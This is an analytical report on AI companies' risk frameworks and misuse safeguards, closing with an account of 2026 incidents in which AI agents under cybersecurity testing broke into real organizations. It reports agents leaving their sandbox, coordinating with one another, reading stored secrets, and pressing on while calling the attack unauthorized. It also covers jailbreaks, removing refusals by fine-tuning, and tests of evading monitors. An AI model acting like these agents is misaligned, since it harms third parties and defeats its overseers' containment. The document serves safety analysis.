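The companies' concern about biological weapons is based largely on test results that did not reassure them. METR's review records that OpenAI thought its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had also found that its earlier o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce such threats. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by comparing novices with and without the model, and by checking how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen.

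A trial of this kind is much better evidence than a biology exam, because a model may contain a lot of knowledge that a novice can't use. The trial's value still depends on the task. If participants write a plan, an expert has to judge whether it would work. If they handle harmless microbes in a laboratory, the trial also tests practical skill. But laboratory trials cost more and take longer, and companies may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

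Several companies therefore design their first tests to rule danger out. A model that scores poorly is probably safe, but one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous and needs further testing. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even though it had no direct evidence. This caution is sensible, but it means we can't use the number of models with extra biological safeguards to judge how many would really help an attacker.

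Under Meta's cyber tests, a model can fail most attempts at simple exercises and still need further testing. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine. If its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats the model as high risk pending harder tests. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 13% per attempt is enough, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. Meta makes the high-risk rating final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

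The evidence is stronger for cyber risk because testers can let a model carry out an entire attack on a closed network, whereas no responsible laboratory would let one complete a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Critical, OpenAI's top cyber tier, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The break-in at Hugging Face had also shown that OpenAI's models could get into a real company's systems.

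### What sceptics get right

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that models add much to the danger. A person with perfect instructions for a biological weapon would have to obtain the pathogen, keep it alive, produce enough of it and release it without being caught or infecting himself. Meta and OpenAI accept this reasoning for nuclear weapons, where they think materials and equipment are a major obstacle. Meta also notes that the path to any catastrophe is often "extremely complex" and involves much besides the model.

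This argument is weaker for biology than for nuclear weapons, because biological materials are easier to get than enriched uranium and more of the difficulty lies in making experiments work. A model that can work out why an experiment failed supplies some of the practical skill that sceptics think an attacker would lack. OpenAI lists accurate troubleshooting as an example of help that would put a model in the second tier. Laboratory trials are needed to test how far such advice can replace years of laboratory experience, and sceptics are right to ask for them before exam scores are treated as evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

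Materials are mostly not an obstacle for cyberattacks, since the attacker needs only computers and a model can do much of the work itself. The better sceptical argument here is that defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first. Meta plans to study how much a capable model would help each side, and to consider giving defenders access that attackers don't get. Defenders have an advantage if they can repair systems quickly, but a hospital running old software may stay vulnerable for months after somebody finds a flaw.

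Sceptics also fairly object to the phrase "cannot rule out", because as models become better at every test, companies will be able to rule out less, whether or not attacks become more likely. Anthropic has met this problem outside misuse too. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If companies can't rule out either danger, the evidence for misuse differs less from the evidence for misalignment than people usually claim.

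### How Meta added loss of control

Meta changed its position on loss of control more visibly than any other large developer. Its February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than "a wide range of theoretical risks". The framework's conditions for including a risk closely matched the Frontier Model Forum's four, but it also required that testers be able to simulate part of the route to the harm.

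On 7 April 2026 Meta added loss of control and kept these conditions. Its definition adds two conditions to the usual one: people can't feasibly regain control, and the systems could have a significant effect on the world. Meta doesn't try to predict which disaster would follow. Instead it looks for the failure of two controls that many such disasters would have to get past:

- People may lose the ability to judge a model before release, because development outruns testing or because the model behaves differently in tests.
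- They may lose the ability to monitor a model in use, because it disables the monitors or learns to act around them.

Meta first gives a model fairly simple tasks, such as finishing software jobs that would take a professional two hours or more, changing its score on a safety test when told to, or completing a side task that conflicts with its main one. If it succeeds at any of these, it faces harder tests of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer, or recognize a monitoring system and get around it undetected. A model can also fail because testers can't rule out that it evaded them.

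Meta also measures what a model tends to do, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. Its illustrative limits for sufficiently capable models are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. Meta says these figures may change.

The framework is much vaguer about what to do with a model that fails. Meta would analyse the threat further and prepare a safety case. Its planned measures include better detection, research on keeping models open to monitoring, and ways to track how much AI speeds up AI research. Much of this is work towards safeguards that don't exist yet, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found across the industry. Meta also left a model's escape from containment on a list of emerging risks that it thought too immature to test rigorously, a few months before OpenAI's models broke out of their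 test environment.

Other parts of the update made Meta's work easier to check. Meta now promises to publish a report on each frontier model it releases, to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and to describe how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down.

The update also changed how Meta handles dangerous models of every kind. The label for the critical level went from "Stop development" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label for the high level went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old version already let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk to a moderate level, so the change is smaller than it looks. Meta also made the levels easier to reach. Previously, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. Now a model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute"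 to one, and critical if merely continuing to develop it could.

### Why Meta changed

Meta explained the new tests in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), saying that as its models became more advanced, it was testing how they performed with greater autonomy. But it also reported that Muse Spark, the model assessed in the accompanying safety report, was not autonomous enough to pose these risks. If growing abilities were the reason for the tests, Meta was preparing for later models.

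The law is at least as good an explanation. California's SB 53 had been in force for three months, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Meta's list of risks is closer to California's than to that of the EU code, which Meta refused to sign. Like California's, it leaves out harmful manipulation, which the EU code includes. OpenAI signed the code and covers all four of its risks, and it says its May framework explains how it meets both sets of rules. But California lets each company write its own framework, so the law can't explain why Meta chose these particular tests.

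Meta may also have been catching up with other companies. Eight of the 12 frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 covered loss of control, misalignment or automated AI research, but Meta's did not. Microsoft had added a separate loss-of-control threshold by February 2026. Meta says it keeps up with technical developments partly by talking to other companies. However, the similar timing is weak evidence of imitation, because companies responding to the same laws would also have changed their frameworks at about the same time.

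Meta's leaders might have become more worried. The new framework puts the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, in charge of testing and safeguards, and his November 2026 post shows that he takes loss of control seriously. But he wrote it seven months after the update, so it doesn't show what he thought when Meta made the change. Zuckerberg's public statements show no such change in his views. In August 2026, four months after Meta began testing for loss of control, he was still calling the balance of power the foundation of safety.

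## Whether common misuse safeguards work when some developers stay out

If most frontier developers adopted a common misuse standard and one stayed out, an attacker could use that developer's model instead. How much the standard would still help depends on what its safeguards can do, how much weaker the nonparticipant's safeguards are, and whether the attacker can download and modify the nonparticipant's model.

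Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", so differences in what they will do come from the safeguards.

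### Safeguards inside the model

Before training a model, developers can use keyword searches or other AI systems to remove documents about, say, weapons development from the text it will learn from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of its members' practices, describes two limits to this filtering. A model needs much of the same dangerous material to help with vaccines or network security, and it may work out things it never read by combining harmless facts from different fields.

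A standard could list the subjects to remove and require developers to test the finished model on them. It should also require tests on related subjects, such as ordinary immunology, because otherwise a developer could pass with a model that is useless to doctors.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of declined requests or reward it for answers that people or other AI systems judge to be better. This changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove its knowledge, so someone who disguises a request may still get an answer. If developers train too hard against this, the model declines ordinary medical questions. A standard should include tests with both dangerous questions and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refused everything would easily meet Meta's usual minimum of handling 80% of dangerous biology questions safely.

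### Filters on requests and answers

To filter conversations as they happen, developers train a smaller AI system, called a classifier, to read requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. When a classifier on Anthropic's Fable model fires, an older, less capable Anthropic model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions when Fable came out in June 2026.

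Before the release, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the cybersecurity filters. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards. But AISI, the British institute, made progress towards one in a brief first test. A standard that required 1,000 hours of testing would therefore mean little unless it also specified how skilled the testers had to be.

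Within days of the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to provide code that exploited a flaw. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

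By September, Anthropic was letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives this change as one reason users could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters. Interventions can fall because a filter makes fewer mistakes or because the company permits more, and the total doesn't show which. To compare filters, companies would need a fixed set of test requests and an agreed list of what to block. They would need to revise the list often, since finding software flaws helped get the model suspended in June and was permitted three months later.

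Biologists had to wait longer because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. Perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut interventions on biology by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about their laboratory results or use it to study for an exam, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

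The November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests (about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, adds that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Customers can notice that a filter interrupts them less, but they can't easily tell whether it still stops attackers, so outside testers would have to check.

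When misuse is rare, most of the sessions that even an accurate filter stops will be honest. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a filter stops 95 of those and 2% of the rest. It stops about 20,000 honest sessions, so more than 99% of its stops are mistakes. A standard should therefore limit the share of honest sessions that a filter stops. If it instead limited the share of stops that are mistakes, even an accurate filter for rare misuse would fail.

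A standard should also account for how much an intervention worsens the user's results. Counting only refusals would miss most of Fable's interventions, since the user still gets an answer from another model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, the model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1. The gap of about five points roughly measures how much the safeguards worsen results for an honest programmer, although some of the lost points may come from tasks that Anthropic meant to block.

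### Vetting, monitoring and theft

A question about how a toxin works could come from a poisoner or a toxicologist, and the wording may not show which. Vetting customers gives the company more information about who is asking. Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and each relaxes only the safeguards that interfere with that profession's work, so a biologist with access to Mythos still faces the cyber filters.

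A common standard could specify what proof of identity and employment a customer must give, and how often the company must check it again. It could include measures of how many impostors get through in trials, how many qualified applicants the company rejects, and how long the others wait. Companies could also accept one another's checks, so that scientists wouldn't have to apply to each one separately, but an impostor who fooled one company would then have access to all of them.

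A company that monitors accounts can look for patterns across many requests and suspend suspicious users. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A user who makes 35 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends him after three, his chance is about 6%. But this works only if he can't open another account, so monitoring depends on checking who customers are.

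Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. In June, Anthropic began keeping business customers' conversations with these models for 30 days. Many customers objected to such rules, and in September Anthropic announced a system in which large customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee, but less well if the customer's managers are planning an attack. A standard could set how long the records must be kept, who may read them, and how quickly a suspicious pattern must reach someone with the power to suspend the account.

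None of these controls applies to a thief who copies the model's files, because he can run the model on his own computers. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Their claims of safety now depended on filters and on protection against theft. He found the evidence for protection against theft much weaker. Anthropic's standard did not cover many insiders with access to the relevant systems, and he thought xAI's claim to be secure against criminals was "very implausible".

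Companies already have a common scale for security. RAND, a research organization, defines five levels by the kind of attacker a company can withstand, with the highest meant for the most capable states. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman thought models needed the third level, while Google DeepMind claimed only the second. A misuse standard could specify a level and have hired intruders test whether companies meet it. It would also have to cover wrongly refused access, since security can also do harm by keeping a company's own safety researchers away from a model.

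### Five models and one attacker

Suppose an attacker tries five equally capable models. Four belong to developers that follow a common standard, and each has a 2% chance of giving him dangerous help over all his attempts with it. The fifth belongs to a developer that stayed out, and the chance for that model is 50%.

He fails only if all five models refuse him. If his result with one model doesn't affect his chances with the others, he fails with probability 0.98⁴ × 0.5, or about 46%, and gets help from at least one model about 54% of the time.

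Even if the four careful developers worked hard and cut their figure to 0.5%, his overall chance would fall only to 51%. If they changed nothing and the fifth developer cut its figure to 2%, his chance would fall to about 10%.

| Each of the four models helps | The fifth model helps | He gets help somewhere, if results are independent | He gets help somewhere, if results fully overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
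| 2% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 5% |

Independence is a strong assumption because developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that works on one may work on another. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which any attack that defeats a stronger safeguard also defeats every weaker one. The attacker's chance of success is then his chance with the weakest model, and the extra work by the four careful developers does not reduce it. Real attacks probably fall between the two columns, and in both the fifth developer has the largest effect on the attacker's chance.

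This makes Underdal's least ambitious programme look better than it did when critics applied it to AI. Suppose the fifth developer will accept a limit of 5% but nothing stricter, and the other four relax their safeguards to match. The attacker's chance is then 23%, less than half of what it would be if the other four adopted a much stricter standard and the fifth refused to join. Any limit below about 13% that all five accept would also do better than that.

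The safeguards that most need to change belong to companies that are less active in setting standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their Standards Authority by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025 and found no public safety framework for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These three may still have safeguards, but outsiders had no published commitments to hold them to.

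A developer outside the agreement can also lead companies inside it to weaken their safeguards. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses from the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that let each company reconsider its safeguards if others don't adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause was the most carefully limited, allowing the company to lower its safeguards only if this did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and requiring it to admit the change publicly and stay more protective than its rival.

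The table shows how a company could use such a clause in good faith and still do harm. While the fifth model helps half the time, the other four developers can let their models' rate go from 0.5% back to 2% and raise the attacker's chance only from 51% to 54%. If the fifth developer later improves to 2%, the same decision raises the attacker's chance from 4% to 10%. The four developers' stricter safeguards are most useful after the fifth improves, so developers that had relaxed them would have to rebuild them at that point.

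The same calculation applies to loss of control. Suppose that four developers each have a 0.1% annual chance of losing control of a model with disastrous results, and a fifth has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control is about 5.4%. Halving the risk at all four careful companies lowers it only to 5.2%, while reducing the fifth developer's risk to 0.1% lowers it to 0.5%. An accident at the fifth company could harm people who have never used its products, even if nobody seeks out the weakest developer, and its competitors' customers would be no safer than its own.

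The five models in the example are equally capable, but real models aren't. If the fifth could explain only what is in a textbook, its help would matter much less. An outsider's weak safeguards are most dangerous when its model is nearly as good as the best. Many people who worry about this are thinking of open-weight models.

### What survives an open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, gives up most of the safeguards described above. Users run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't vet them, monitor their accounts or suspend them. Protecting the weights against theft no longer makes sense either, since they are already public. A company that builds a product on an open model can add filters, many of them free to download, but an attacker will leave them out.

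Users can remove a model's refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. The Frontier Model Forum reports research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough. Researchers have also tried unlearning, which aims to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, but the forum warns that a small set of examples may be enough to restore it.

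Filtering the training data should be the hardest safeguard to undo, because users can't recover knowledge the model never learned. But they can supply it by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or including the relevant documents with a question. This takes more effort and knowledge than removing refusals, so data filtering may stop a novice but only slow down an expert. In 2025 the forum still thought researchers needed to find out which harmful outputs filtering could prevent by itself.

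A common standard for open-weight models would therefore need different requirements. Testers could first remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on relevant scientific material, and then measure what it can do. The developer would release the weights only if this altered model stayed below the capability threshold. Testers would be assuming that every removable safeguard will fail, and the developer would have to get the test right the first time because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

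Developers can also get around a closed model's safeguards through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copy picks up abilities but not the safeguards around them. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a committee of the US Congress in June that this is especially dangerous when someone then releases the copy openly (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and Fable's filters are designed to detect them. A common standard could require similar defences, since a distiller blocked by Anthropic can go to a competitor.

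Once a developer that stays out releases a downloadable model with some dangerous ability, and people can remove its refusals, the chance that the model helps an attacker is close to 100%. Filters on closed models then do little to keep that ability from attackers, though they still restrict access to abilities that open models lack. If an open model matched Fable in biology nine months after Fable's release (an invented figure), the filters would have delayed attackers' access by nine months. That could be long enough to vaccinate laboratory staff or repair widely used software, but only if somebody used the time to do so.

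When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and repelled the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). By then, an open model was good enough for demanding professional work, although its use in defence doesn't show that it could have carried out the attack.

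### The case for open release

Supporters of open models can cite Hugging Face, which couldn't get the help it needed from closed models when it was attacked. A vetting programme might have solved this, but only if the company had enrolled before the attack. An organization that has already downloaded an open model can use it in an emergency without anyone's permission.

An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also can't lose access to it. When the US government acted against Fable and Mythos in June, customers around the world lost both models for almost three weeks because of a decision they had no part in. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Indonesia has good reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off. Organizations can also keep confidential data in-house, and independent researchers can examine the model's parameters without asking its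 developer.

Many companies want this. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance later in July to give defenders open tools that they can control, and its founding partners included Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM, Salesforce and Hugging Face. More than 30 companies joined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance's membership shows that large businesses as well as hobbyists would oppose a ban on releasing open models, though it doesn't measure how many people use them.

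These arguments are much stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. A model that finds software flaws is useful to thousands of firms that have to defend their own systems. Very few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do usually work at institutions that a vetting programme could recognize. Developers could reasonably agree to publish models with strong cyber abilities while keeping the most dangerous biological abilities behind a filter, though this would be hard with a general-purpose model, since its weights contain both.

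### Defences outside the model

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker used. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized manufacturers, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The Frontier Model Forum lists better screening of DNA orders, wastewater testing for pathogens and improved protective equipment among the measures AI developers could support.

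If such measures stop four-fifths of the attackers who have got dangerous help from a model, the chance in the first example that an attacker gets past both the models and the outside defences falls from 54% to about 11%. That is almost as large a reduction as if the fifth developer had joined the standard, and it doesn't require persuading that developer. But a customer whom one DNA manufacturer turns away can try another, so manufacturers need common screening rules for the same reason that AI developers need common safeguards.

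In cybersecurity, the main outside defence is to repair software before attackers find its flaws. Vetted access to Mythos gives defenders a head start. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find in the Firefox browser, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Open models can't later help anyone exploit the flaws Mozilla repairs in the meantime, provided users install the updates.

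Firefox has skilled engineers and updates automatically. Meserole worries more about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Skilled attackers may not have thought these targets worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort required. Whatever AI developers agree on, a water company with one technician will still need someone to install security fixes.

### What the Forum's members tell one another

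When somebody finds a way past one company's safeguards, the others benefit from hearing about it quickly. In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as groups trying to break into or manipulate a model
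- worrying abilities, including those related to weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously

Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covered only members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that companies had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful purposes. A common filter standard would need these materials.

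The update gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many reports members exchange or what they do with them. The forum could publish a few aggregate figures without helping attackers. The most useful would be how long members typically take to fix a flaw after another member reports it, and how many shared jailbreaks still work on any member's model a month later.

Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell one another, which gives them a reason to withhold security information. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what they can share, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also argued for clearer protections in May. In the Amazon episode in June, one Forum member's research on another's model led to a worldwide suspension. A company might hesitate to tell its rivals about a flaw if the government could respond like that.

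Afterwards, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, including a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. Such a scale would help companies and officials respond differently to minor and major flaws. Sunstein recommends narrow, practical agreements of this sort, and companies could adopt the scale without joining the forum.

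The forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing could do the most good here, because companies with weak safeguards have the most to learn from a list of known flaws. But they may also be the least able to keep the list secret. If it leaked before everyone had fixed the flaws, attackers could use it against the careful companies too, so members may want a newcomer to improve its security before they share the list.

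## Whether safeguards against misuse also protect against misaligned models

Between July and September 2026, four developers confirmed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, although no one had wanted them to. These break-ins are the best available evidence of how misuse safeguards perform when the danger comes from the model itself. If the safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment, a company that doubts the risk of misalignment still gets some protection against it, and its disagreement with more worried companies matters less.

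### The break-ins of 2026

All the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the developer gives a model some software or a fictional company to attack and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it got in. Developers switch off the filters that customers' requests normally go through so they can measure the most the model can do.

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on 898 such tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. It had blocked internet access and meant each agent to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that stuck agents began leaving messages for one another, exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's software to reach the internet, and looked for answers at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*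 (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

Most of these agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. They kept going because they incorrectly judged that the automatic grader might reject the answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. Another wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. OpenAI concluded that its models' actions were misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot".

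Anthropic then searched its own records. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the internet connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognized that the company was real and carried on, and it reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
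- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

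In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Google's incidents happened in May. Its model Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had again accidentally left internet access open. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one run and used credentials it found in public repositories in two others. The model entered three companies' systems and stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Google told Xinhua that the model had caused no damage and that the incidents were not misalignment (*Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

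Meta has published the least. Its model Muse Spark exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Google and Meta describe their incidents roughly as mistakes by models that had been given wrong information, rather than as deliberate wrongdoing. Anthropic did the same in July, when it blamed its own incidents more on the test setup and its operations than on misaligned models. Much of the evidence supports this view. Two of the fictional companies shared names with real ones, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic still believes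 that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

This explanation works less well for OpenAI, whose agents broke through its block on internet access. It also fails for a test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions in that test too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

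By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about its own incidents. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. If false information had caused the attack, better information should have stopped it. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued as the signs of a real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, kept attacking in most of the repeats, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

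Anthropic now attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. This is the most convincing account of the incidents so far. A sealed environment would have prevented all four break-ins, but so would a model that made sure it had permission before attacking. A company that fixes only the environment is relying on never making another mistake with it.

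Google's conclusion would be easier to accept if similar experiments showed that Gemini reliably stops. Gemini stopped all three times, but a model that stops only half the time would have a one in eight chance of doing the same.

The distinction hardly matters to the companies whose systems were attacked. In an August letter about Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on containment and disclosure. Such rules would help under either explanation.

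### Hard cases between misuse and misalignment

The break-ins were not misuse, because nobody at the four developers intended harm. The developers had asked for an attack, but not on a real company. Safeguards against criminals are relevant to these incidents because the models used the skills that a criminal would want from them.

Other cases are harder to classify. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code until another agent sent it a message with instructions to go ahead. If a criminal had written that message, the break-in would have been misuse, but the agent's willingness to follow a stranger's instructions would still have been a fault in the model that a developer would have to correct in training.

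An insider could also secretly train a model to serve him. He would intend the harm, and the model would act against the wishes of its developer and its other users. Vetting customers wouldn't catch him, but strict limits on who can change a model might stop him.

Misalignment can also weaken a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that could be solved by cheating. It reports that in simulations, the model attacked other organizations' systems and was willing to give advice on making biological weapons if this would satisfy a grader. Even a company that worries only about terrorists therefore has a reason to keep such tasks out of its training.

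A conduct rule against entering computers without their owners' permission would avoid some of these difficulties, because it covers every break-in of 2026 regardless of the models' goals. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports similar wording in the White House accord.

### The measures one by one

Most misuse safeguards apply when outside customers use a model. A misaligned model may act inside the company before release, where there are often no filters. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked seven developers for safeguards against their own models and found none.

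| Measure | When a customer is the danger | When the model is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Theft protection | Stops people copying the model | Helps if it also limits what the model can reach from inside |
| Customer vetting | Keeps impostors away from less restricted models | Almost no help |
| Request filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Help if they also check actions during internal work |
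| Activity monitoring | Finds suspicious accounts | Helps if it covers training and tests |
| Capability tests | Show which safeguards a model needs | Show what damage it could do, but not what it would do |
| Incident reporting | Warns others about attackers | Helps if staff recognize the problem and pass it on |
| Outside audit | Checks whether safeguards stop attackers | Helps if auditors can examine internal use |

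**Theft protection** is the most useful of these safeguards against a misaligned model, because some of the barriers that stop thieves also stop a model from escaping. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to its models' files and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that some security measures would help if a model misbehaved during internal use. But unlike a thief, an agent starts inside the network and may already have passwords and permission to run code. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the company's own security monitoring. A company would need to treat its models as possible intruders, and Anthropic now lists its own models hacking their way out among the risks its security must address.

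**Customer vetting** does almost nothing to protect against a misaligned model, because a background check on a customer gives no information about the model. AISI would pass any sensible check, yet Mythos 5 still took unauthorized actions in AISI's test. Vetting can slightly increase the danger, because approved customers get a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has responded with rules requiring its testing partners to check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may attack, and watch it in real time.

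Request filters can also catch some misaligned behavior if they examine what a model writes and does. A filter that looks only for malicious requests would have found none in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, since the requests came from the developers. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a separate check on agents' actions would have blocked two of them. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that customers use. Neither company had these protections running in those tests.

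A misuse filter is built to detect particular kinds of harm, even if it runs everywhere the model is used. It can detect a misaligned model's attack on a server because criminals attack servers too. But if a model doing research for its developer exaggerated the results of a safety experiment or left a subtle weakness in some code, its work might contain nothing the filter was trained to block.

Companies applied **activity monitoring** differently to customers and to their own tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud and biological misuse. Over much of the same period, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact, and the January break-in went unnoticed until August. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security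 firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long developers took to notice such behaviour.

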